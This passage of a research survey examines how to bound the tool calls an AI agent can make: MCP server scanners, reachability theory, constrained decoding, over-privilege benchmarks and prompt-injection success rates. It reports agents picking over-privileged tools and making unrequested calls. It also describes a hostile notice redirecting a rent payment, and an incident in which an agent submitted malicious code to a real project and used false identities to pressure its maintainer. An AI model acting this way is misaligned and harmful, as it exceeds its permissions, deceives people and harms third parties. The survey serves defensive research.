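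Their November 2026 scan looked for such combinations, and for flaws in single tools, in 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They had collected the servers from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses an LLM to propose which handler belongs to each tool name, and accepts a match only after checking it against the source code. The system then extracts the handler and the local functions it calls, and an LLM labels where outside data enters and where sensitive operations occur.

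SCAN-MCP looks for combinations by asking an LLM, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs. The answers form a graph, which ordinary code searches for chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation. For each candidate chain, the LLM drafts a test and specifies its expected effect.

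This produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved more than one tool. The reports are unconfirmed, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities. To estimate how many were right, the team ran the drafted tests for 100 sampled servers on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 of 150 reports, or 83% (95% confidence interval 77% to 89%). Some of the other 26 failed only because the team lacked a login or a storage service that the test required. The team confirmed 19 of 20 reports that involved more than one tool, and the last tool did not produce the effect by itself in any of the 19.

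This precision is unusually high for the field. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners label 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts sampled in the study were correct.

SCAN-MCP still misses quite a few flaws. When the team switched off the filters that discard poorly supported proposals, they confirmed 168 flaws on the same 100 servers, including all of the original 124. The full system therefore finds at most 74% of the known flaws. It also left out 10.7% of all tools because it couldn't match them to a handler, and it doesn't look for combinations across servers, although many agents connect to several at once. The 19 confirmed combinations came from only nine servers, all with fewer than 50 tools, but servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the combination reports in the full scan.

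Zha and colleagues also ran a Cisco scanner that, in the configuration they used, checks whether a tool's code matches its description. It reported two mismatches across the 100 servers, and both reports were wrong. Based on the June measurement, about a third of such servers should have had a mismatch. The two checkers evidently differ widely in what they count as a mismatch, so a deployer can conclude little from a clean result without knowing what the scanner looks for.

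### Finding where a tool's code begins

An analyser has to find a tool's code before it can trace what the tool does. General-purpose analysers recognise the usual entry points of web applications, such as the line that connects an address to a function, but MCP servers register their tools in more varied ways. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined 100 Python projects and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. In 54 of the Python projects, a marker above a function declared it to be a tool, which is easy to recognise. But 44 of the JavaScript and TypeScript projects sent every call to one general handler, which used the tool's name to select the function to run. An analyser that doesn't follow this selection may miss the tool or mix up the data of different tools.

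Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, handles this in two passes. The first finds every place where a server announces a tool, and the second finds every place where it routes a call by name, including chains of `if` statements, lookup tables and function names built at run time. It then matches the results by tool name. In the paper's example, a server announces a tool called `fetch_html`, and a general handler passes calls with that name to the function `Fetcher.html`. The analyser records that function and branch as the entry point, and traces the tool's arguments only from there. It also traces backwards from what the tool returns to find outside content that could reach the model.

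MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. MCPScan, which is also designed for MCP, found 11, and the general analysers Snyk Code, Semgrep and CodeQL found 10, 8 and 1. Every case in the set was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure false alarms. In a separate collection of real cases, removing MCP-BiFlow's entry-point step cut confirmed findings by about a third, from 424 to 287.

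The team then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, 111 of which led to code execution. One was in a text editor whose command for viewing files also accepts folders and passes the folder's path to a shell. The code checks only that the path is absolute, so a deployer who permits the command because it seems harmless also lets the agent run arbitrary shell commands.

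### Running the tools

Dynamic analysis runs the server and records what it does, so it doesn't need to search for entry points. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) compares static and dynamic analysis using a toolkit that does both. The static half searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky operations. The dynamic half starts the server in an isolated container and sends its tools hostile arguments, while a monitor in the operating system's kernel records commands, file access and network connections.

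The team tried the static analyser and the sandbox runs on nine servers from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable examples. The analyser flagged the two written in Python and missed all seven written in JavaScript. The sandbox runs flagged all nine.

This is weak evidence about static analysis in general. The static analyser missed the JavaScript servers because it doesn't support JavaScript, and MCP-BiFlow does. The set is also tiny and contains no harmless servers, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a name that imitates another server's. The monitor may have been mostly recording activity that these servers have in common.

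Each approach has blind spots that a better test set wouldn't remove. Pattern matching misses operations the code performs indirectly, and it flags harmless code that contains a suspicious word. Data-flow analysis such as MCP-BiFlow's does better, but it can miss handlers created at runtime. A sandbox run records only what the test inputs trigger. A tool that uploads files only on Fridays, or only when it finds a real bank credential, could pass every run, so the record is an inner bound on the tool's effects.

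Many servers don't run. Of the 400 servers Afsar drew at random, 150 never started and another 53 needed credentials. Chen and colleagues used a team of LLM agents to repair servers, which made dynamic analysis possible for about 37,000 of 64,611.

The deployer can call a remote server's tools and read the replies but can't observe what the server stores or passes on. Published source code helps only if the operator is running the same code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that live servers can differ from their repositories because of version mismatches, added wrappers and the operator's settings.

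A deployer has more control over a local server, because they can restrict the process without knowing what the code does. Huang and colleagues' toolkit recommends giving a tool access only to the folders it needs, preferably read-only. The deployer can also block network access. In a container without a network connection, the PDF converter described as working locally couldn't upload anything. It would also fail to convert the file, so the deployer would find out that the description was wrong.

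## Can a model be proved unable to make a given call?

The rent agent's code allows a call that redirects standing order 6. Analysing the code can't remove that call from the outer bound, because whether the call is made depends on the model's output. A proof that no wording of the landlord's notice leads this model to write the call would let the deployer remove it from the bound without changing any tools. Published theory doesn't supply such a proof for a full-size model, and some of it suggests that one would be very hard to get. Deployers can rule out calls with certainty, but only by restricting what the model can write or what the software will accept.

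### Reachable outputs

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control, asks which states an operator can steer a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Let *x*₀ be text that is already fixed in the context, and let *u* be a prompt that somebody can choose freely. The reachable output set is

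*R*(*x*₀) = { *y* : some prompt *u* makes the model produce *y* from *x*₀ },

and *R*ᵏ(*x*₀) is the same set with prompts limited to *k* tokens. The analysis assumes greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token, so the same context always gives the same output.

For the rent agent, *x*₀ would contain the tool schemas and the user's request, *u* would be the text of the notice, and *y* would be the call that redirects order 6. Searching for a notice that produces this call gives only an inner bound on this set.

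Bhargava and colleagues did prove an impossibility result, for a single attention head. Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens. A head represents each token as a vector, and its output at each position is a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The output therefore has one part that comes from the prompt and one that comes from the fixed text. If the fixed text's part points partly in a direction at right angles to the target, the prompt's part has to cancel it, and the prompt's part has a limited size. The target is unreachable if, at any position *i*,

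‖*Y*⊥,ᵢ‖ > *k* γᵢ.

The left side is the size of the right-angle component of the head's output for the fixed text alone. On the right, γᵢ is computed from the head's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted size of a token vector.

The theorem covers every prompt of up to *k* tokens, which testing could not do. But a model has many heads in many layers, with other computations in between, and the theorem does not cover the combination. The limit also grows in proportion to *k*, so it is 500 times looser for a web page of 5,000 tokens than for a ten-token prompt. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the theoretical upper bounds as results about self-attention and relies on prompt search for lower bounds.

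In their 2023 paper, Bhargava and colleagues ran searches of this kind on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the model continue with the true next token. They found a prompt of at most 10 tokens for over 97% of the passages. They also tried target tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely. On Falcon-7b, they succeeded for only 46% of these targets, but the successes included some of the least likely tokens, which needed at most 4 prompt tokens. These are small, old models, and each output was a single token, whereas a tool call has dozens. They left tool use to future work.

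### Why a tiny probability doesn't exclude a call

There are two problems with measuring how likely the model is to write the hostile call and treating a small enough probability as zero.

A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. If the agent samples from the full distribution, every call has some chance of appearing in every context. Suppose the hostile call has 30 tokens and each has a probability of 1 in 100. The whole call then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which we could ignore in practice if it stayed that low.

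But that probability applies to only one context, and the attacker can write part of the context. If a different notice raised each token's probability to 99%, the same call would appear in 74% of runs. The probabilities of the least likely tokens in the 2023 experiments rose in this way. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens and give the rest a probability of exactly zero, but this doesn't help much, because the context also determines which tokens are excluded.

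### What surjectivity proves

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers of the common modern type are surjective for all settings of the weights except a set of zero volume. Training is extremely unlikely to land on one of the exceptions.

The core of the proof is short. In these models, each block adds a correction to its input, which it computes from a normalised copy:

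*g*(*x*) = *x* + *f*(LN(*x*)).

Normalisation (LN) keeps the copy within a fixed size, so the correction can't exceed some maximum *M*, however large *x* is. To produce a chosen output *y*, we need an *x* that satisfies *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). The right-hand side is always within *M* of *y*, so it maps any large enough ball around the origin into itself. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map of a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the input we need. The same argument works for sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is surjective.

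This result doesn't depend on the training data or method, so safety training can't make any output of the network unreachable in this sense. Jiang and Haghtalab take this as evidence that safety training isn't a sufficient defence by itself.

The theorem doesn't show that a suitable notice exists. It allows any vectors as input embeddings, which represent tokens inside the model, but somebody who types text can only use the vectors in the model's fixed table, one for each token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the vector proved to exist will almost certainly not be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results don't directly apply to attacks through prompts.

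The theorem also treats the outputs at all positions together, with a freely chosen input vector for each, whereas an agent's model generates one token at a time and reads its own earlier output. For a two-step version of this process, the same paper proves that the network is never surjective, because the second output vector can differ from the first by only a bounded amount. This rules out certain pairs of vectors, but many different vectors lead to the same token, so the result doesn't give the deployer a call that the model can't make either.

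Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce 45 given sentences. Twenty came from 2025 newspaper articles that GPT-2 couldn't have seen, and 25 were strings of random words. They found inputs for all 45, at about ten seconds per token. These vectors didn't have to correspond to text that someone could type, and even where a suitable text exists, finding it could take too much computation. However, an attacker who wants a particular tool call knows exactly what output to aim for, which Jiang and Haghtalab consider an important advantage.

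For the rent agent, the theorem mainly means that the architecture and training alone can't prove the model unable to redirect order 6. A proof would also have to use the fact that the attacker is limited to text, and nobody has a good mathematical description of how that limit affects a full-size model.

### Estimating the set from samples

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) does not use the model's internals. It starts by counting possible outputs. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write at most *V*^τ different outputs of τ tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a call of 20 tokens, the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, which is too high to rule out any call of interest.

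Counting the possible inputs is more useful. A model using greedy decoding gives one output for each context, so if a landlord could only choose among five standard notices, the agent's next step could be one of at most five calls. If the serving software is deterministic, the deployer could test all five notices and know whether any of them leads to the given call. The deployer can't do this when the landlord can write free text, because there are too many possible inputs to test.

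For larger input spaces, the method estimates the reachable set by sampling. The user sorts outputs into *N* categories, chooses a distribution of inputs, and sets a probability *p* below which an outcome doesn't count. A category with probability at least *p* escapes *m* independent samples with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. Adding this up over *N* categories and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

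*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*),

with at least *N* samples in any case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the samples then include every category that counts. The method needs no assumptions about how the model works.

Suppose we sort runs of the rent agent into those that change order 6 and those that don't, with *p* = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The formula asks for 3,688 runs. (*GenCtrl*'s own worked example has eight categories with the same *p* and δ, and gives 2,204 samples. The formula actually gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms, and with so few samples the bound on the chance of missing a category would be 88% instead of 5%.)

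If none of the 3,688 runs changes order 6, Cheng and colleagues would call that outcome unreachable with 95% confidence. That overstates the result, which is only that the outcome is rarer than 1 in 1,000 for notices drawn from the chosen distribution. They warn that their guarantees don't transfer to a different distribution. If the sample consisted of ordinary letters from landlords, we learn very little from it about a letter written to hijack the agent. An attacker also revises the text after each failure, so the attempts aren't independent draws.

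*GenCtrl* then estimates a "controllable set", the outputs that the chosen inputs can reach from nearly all starting contexts. It samples contexts and keeps only the outputs reached from every one. This is useful for judging whether users can reliably get what they ask for. In one test, the team asked for sentences with a given average word length, and Qwen3-4B's controllable set covered only 7% of the range. But all the requests followed one template, and asking the model to repeat a supplied sentence would presumably have reached many of the missing values. Even an accurate controllable set would be the wrong basis for permissions, because an attacker needs only one context in which the redirect works. A call can therefore fall outside the set and still be dangerous.

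In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) consider it largely infeasible to analyse how a model's internal state develops from layer to layer, and propose correcting that state while the model runs. One such method reads a feature, such as negativity, from the internal state and makes the smallest change that keeps the reading within a chosen range. This mathematically guarantees that the reading stays in range, but not that the text does, since the reading may track the feature imperfectly. For a tool call, a more direct option is to constrain the call itself.

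### Constraints that exclude calls

Constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can pick next. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual algorithm. Before each choice, a separate program checks every token in the vocabulary to see whether adding it to the text so far could still lead to a valid output. The program sets the probability of each token that fails to zero, and the model samples from those that remain. If the schema allows only 7 as the order number, the model can't write 6 there, whatever the notice contains.

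Schema validation excludes the same calls, but after the model has written them. The model can write anything, and the agent code checks each finished call against the schema and refuses to execute it if it doesn't fit. Either way, the proof is about a short, ordinary program, so it holds for any model as long as the check is correct and every call passes through it.

That second condition matters in practice. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) cites a benchmark of six decoding frameworks on ten thousand real schemas, in which support for schema features varied substantially. A deployer who relies on a particular restriction should therefore also validate the call in the agent code, especially when decoding happens on a provider's servers.

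Whether a call can be ruled out depends largely on what the schema restricts. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes constraints on format from constraints that write the possible answers into the schema. Requiring the order number to be an integer constrains only the format, so both standing orders remain available. A fixed list of values (an "enum") rules out any value not on it.

A fixed list can have side effects, because masking removes options without changing how the model scores the rest. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested lists of tool names on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each request came with ten tools, and for half the requests none of the tools fitted, so the right answer was "None". Omitting "None" from the list would have made declining impossible, but even with it included, correct refusals fell compared with free generation in four of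 the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose on requests that did need a tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off in other small models and suggests that the list biases them towards calling a tool. Larger models may be less affected, but *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a risk that doesn't depend on size, which is that a constraint can turn a visible format error into a correctly formatted but wrong decision.

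### The rent task with a fixed list

Suppose the tool for updating standing orders takes an order number, a recipient and an amount, and the developer replaces the free-text order number with a list containing only 7. The model can no longer redirect order 6. But if the hostile notice has worked and the model tries to send order 6 to the attacker's account, constrained decoding forces the order number to 7. The recipient field is still free text, so the model may well fill in the attacker's account. The attacker would then receive the rent instead of the Spotify payment.

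Validation would reject the original call and return an error, which would at least appear in the log. The model could still retry with order 7, and that call would pass. To prevent the second call, the developer has to set the recipient to a fixed value or remove the field.

| Call | Order number is free text | Order number must be 7 | Order number must be 7, no recipient field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
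| Order 7, amount 1,200 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Order 6, paid to the attacker | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Order 7, paid to the attacker | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Order 7, amount 12,000 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The last row needs a limit on the amount. If the schema accepts whole numbers from 1,100 to 1,300, the agent can make 201 different calls, only one of which is right. Narrowing the range further would require knowing the new rent, which appears only in the notice. The schema also checks each call separately, so preventing too many repeated calls requires a cap on the agent's loop.

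A model can be as inaccurate within the permitted set of calls as it was before the restriction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed calls gained 0.0 percentage points in accuracy on a standard function-calling benchmark when a schema constrained their decoding. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports calls that all satisfied their schemas, though some contained the wrong location.

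Somebody also has to write the list. Listing every standing order on the account would be easy, but that list would include order 6. To list only order 7, whoever writes the list has to know, from a source other than the notice, that this task concerns the rent and that order 7 pays it.

### Treating the model as the worst case

A schema restricts each call separately, but some harm depends on what has already happened or on how the environment responds. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) extends the idea to whole tasks. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected folder, and sorts tool calls into a finite number of types. A filter lists the types allowed in each situation, always including one that stops and hands control to a person.

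The method then assumes that the model will always choose the most dangerous permitted call. If *V*ₖ(*s*) is the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state from situation *s* within *k* calls, then

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where *P* gives the chance that call *a* leads to situation *s*′. Unsafe states have the value 1. For example, if a permitted call does irreversible harm once in 1,000 uses and otherwise changes nothing, a model that repeats it 20 times causes harm with a probability of about 2%. The filter can forbid calls until this figure is low enough. Since *P* is unknown, Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs and use the worst values that the logs can't rule out.

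The bound holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for any model behind the filter. In a simulated file system, the filter kept seven controllers, six of them built on language models, to zero unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The bound assumes that the engineer has listed every situation in the environment that a call could lead to, and that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next.

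The call types must also distinguish the arguments that matter. If all updates to standing orders shared one type, the worst-case model would make the redirect, so the filter could certify the task as safe only by forbidding the rent update too. Splitting the type by order number and recipient solves this, but the engineer must then write the same lists as in the schema.

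## Which calls do models make in tests, with and without hostile input?

Code and schemas determine which calls a model is allowed to make, but only running the model shows which of them it makes. Any call it makes in a test is reachable, whether or not the input was hostile, so tests with ordinary requests also add to the inner bound.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

When several tools can do the same job, a model may pick one with far more power than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to record a new manager for an employee. Three of the tools make the change through the HR system, with its usual checks and audit log. The other three get the same result by skipping the HR process, writing directly to the database,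 or updating every company directory with master credentials. Each of the six tools can do the job alone. For every scenario, two LLM judges and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would work. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent calls a stronger tool before it has tried every weaker one.

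By this measure, the rates for eleven models ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six models exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 53 scenarios (9.7%). It used a stronger tool immediately in 5 of them, after one weaker tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method to Qwen2.5-7B, its refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful tasks rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its over-privileged rate also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, since updating an employee's manager isn't harmful. Training aimed at the choice of tool worked better, cutting the over-privileged rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

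A cheaper idea is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. In one condition, they added a label to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In another, they instructed the model to follow least privilege and to retry failed tools, or try others at the same level, before using anything stronger. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the highest rate of the five larger models, were:

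| Text added | Stronger tool while a weaker one was untried | Stronger tool at any point | Completed without a stronger tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column makes the labels look much better than they are because it leaves out runs in which the agent tries all three weaker tools once, gets three temporary errors, and then uses a stronger tool, even though retrying any of the weaker ones would have worked. With labels alone, most of the escalation moved into this group. The labels mainly changed the order in which the model tried its tools, while the instruction more often led it to retry. The middle column is the relevant one for an inner bound, and it was still 39.3% with both the labels and the instruction.

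Parkinson and colleagues ran the three smaller models again with every tool working the first time. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in only 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the weaker tools failed at first. A test in which no tool fails would therefore miss most of these calls. They also labelled each tool with its typical response time, which has nothing to do with privilege. The label didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, and it raised them from 18.6% to 30.7% on DeepSeek-v3.2, so even an irrelevant change to the tool descriptions can change what a model does.

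Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate without any added text, 1.5%, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It typically tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a safe way to fail, but it partly explains the low rate.

### Calls nobody requested

A model can also make calls unrelated to the request. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OVERACT* with 720 requests in eight areas involving private data, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. A user who asks for their account balance needs one call, but an agent may also fetch their transactions, savings details or card information. Human annotators decided which tools each request needed by reading it strictly literally.

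All seven models in the study called more tools than necessary, with about 0.7 extra calls per request. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's ratio is low partly because it left out more of the needed calls.

The wording of the request had the biggest effect on how many unnecessary calls the models made. Every task came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version that needed the same tools. The models made almost no extra calls on precise requests, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed on vague ones. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, had no measurable effect.

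Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose an agent gives a tool probability θ of being needed. Leaving out a needed call costs *c*⁻ and making an unneeded one costs *c*⁺. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when (1 − θ)*c*⁺ < θ*c*⁻, or

θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻).

If an incomplete answer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary lookup, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to interpret the pattern and don't claim that models do the calculation.

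The literal standard is strict, so some of the calls it counts as extra were welcome. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, they considered 93% unwanted, but that figure is based on only 30 calls.

Zhang and colleagues also put a list of permitted tools in the prompt. When the list contained exactly the tools needed, the ratio fell to 0.96. When they added spare tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spare tools. Nothing enforced these lists, so the result concerns the model's behaviour rather than a permission layer. It suggests that a model will use spare permissions even when nobody is attacking it.

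On moderate and vague requests, requiring the model to justify each planned call made the ratio slightly worse, raising it from 2.28 to 2.42. Telling the model to remove unjustified calls lowered the ratio to 1.74.

Models rarely invent arguments that the schema doesn't list. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tools whose servers silently accept extra parameters, such as one that turns off a sandbox. The requests called for these hidden abilities, and in half of the tests the prompt encouraged the model to find a way. The models submitted a risky hidden parameter in six of 768 tests (0.78%), and all six cases came from three open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Six cases are still enough to put such calls in the inner bound for those three models, so a deployer needs schema validation to block the calls.

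### Actions that no tool list names

These benchmarks give the model a short list of tools. An agent with a computer and open internet access can do far more than a list of its tools would suggest.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

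In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas noticed the malware and warned the maintainer, who refused the submission. An agent also sent harmful files to real people, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and left notes on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents in the same exercise used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

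No agent broke out of its sandbox. Each step used the computer and the connection that AISI had provided, so a broad outer bound, such as "anything one can do over the internet", included all 19 actions. But nobody would know from such a broad bound to expect false identities. A list of the agent's tools wouldn't have helped either, because it wouldn't have included a tool for deceiving a maintainer. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had authority rather than permission, since the attack would have worked through a person with the right to approve the code.

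AISI lists several conditions that made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in correctly configured runs. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it is unclear how far they understood that the people were real. These caveats matter a lot for estimating how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, but less for an inner bound, which needs only one occurrence.

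Testers can also be wrong about what an agent is connected to. Anthropic found four other incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An outer bound based on the intended setup would have been false in all four cases.

### How tests score an attack

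In a test with hostile input, the testers add an attacker's goal to an ordinary task. The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the agent achieves that goal.

AgentDojo, the source of the rent task, contains 97 user tasks, which Debenedetti and colleagues combined with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the final state, so the scores don't depend on an LLM's judgement, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a normal request, to test whether the agent can do it at all. If it can't, a low attack success rate isn't evidence of how well the model resists.

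A check on the final state shows only whether an attack succeeded, but a deployer also needs to know which calls the agent made. If the agent starts to follow the hostile text but gets a call's argument wrong, the check counts the attack as a failure. The calls it made still belong in the inner bound, so the deployer should keep the full log of calls as well as the score.

AgentDojo's tools are simulations. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a test built from ten real MCP servers with a total of 122 tools for managing things like cloud infrastructure, email and files. An LLM wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 hostile ones, each with a list of the tools it should involve. The servers run in a container that the testers can reset after an attack, and a logger records what they send to outside services. Four models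 each faced 500 attacks in each of two kinds of agent loop.

The attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average when the model chose each call after seeing the result of the last one, and in 79.1% when it wrote a complete plan before it began. Planning lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2%, but the rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%.

These rates are very high, partly because GrantBox tests models without added defences and GPT-5 dates from 2025. The paper also doesn't explain exactly when it counts an attack as successful. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

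### Attack success rates for recent models

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The rates for recent models are mostly much lower than GrantBox's.

OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6 to its system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks through chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the version in AISI's exercise. Attacks hidden in content that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time, which is the relevant rate for an agent that reads other people's letters.

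Sol's results differed in other tests. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that the model scored a perfect 1.000 in the system card on known attacks through connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 on a harder set involving search and function calls.

Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for attacks on coding agents running Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. The attacks adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

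The number of attempts can change the result completely. SuperAlign, a blog, reproduces figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model:

| Agent | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operates a computer through its screen | off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | on | 200 | 57.1% |
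| Writes code with terminal tools | off | 200 | 0% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.822ⁿ, which is 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts can't all have had the same chance. Presumably the attacker succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never succeeded in about a fifth of them. A deployer therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the single-attempt rate alone, and needs results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 doesn't include these results.

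The coding agent's 0% also deserves some caution. Opus 4.8, a later model, had a rate of 2.09% on coding tasks. Newer models usually resist attacks better, so the attacks or the scenarios had probably become harder.

Other evidence suggests that clean results often reflect the limits of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that those tests could no longer reveal many weaknesses. OpenAI responded by training a model to find attacks automatically. PromptArmor, another security company, says on the page for its benchmark *FrontierBreach* that it has successful attacks against every provider's leading models, and that no other known benchmark has had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in this result. If the claim is right, though, every other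 known benchmark recorded no successful attacks on a model that was in fact vulnerable.

A good result against prompt injection is also weak evidence of how a model acts on its own initiative. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In AISI's exercise a month later, the same model took most of the unsanctioned actions while pursuing the task AISI had given it.

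### How much do the benchmarks miss?

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how complete existing safety benchmarks are. Their system, SafeAudit, generates new test cases for the same tools and checks whether lessons from the old benchmark would have prevented the new failures. The test cases mostly use requests from well-meaning users, with no attacker.

SafeAudit first gives an LLM the descriptions of an environment's tools. The LLM proposes chains of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and considers where each chain could go wrong. For example, the agent may pick one of several search results without asking, use an argument from an earlier step that is now out of date, or fail to check that an action took effect.

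The LLM then turns each pattern into specific test cases, varying who the user is and how much they leave to the agent. One case may involve a finance chief running payroll, and another a charity treasurer paying out grants. Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases per environment, with 20 for each of 25 patterns.

SafeAudit covers only the tool-call sequences that are plausible according to an LLM, so what the paper calls enumeration is a sample. With 11 tools, as in AgentDojo's banking environment, there are 16,104 possible sequences of one to four calls, not counting different choices of arguments.

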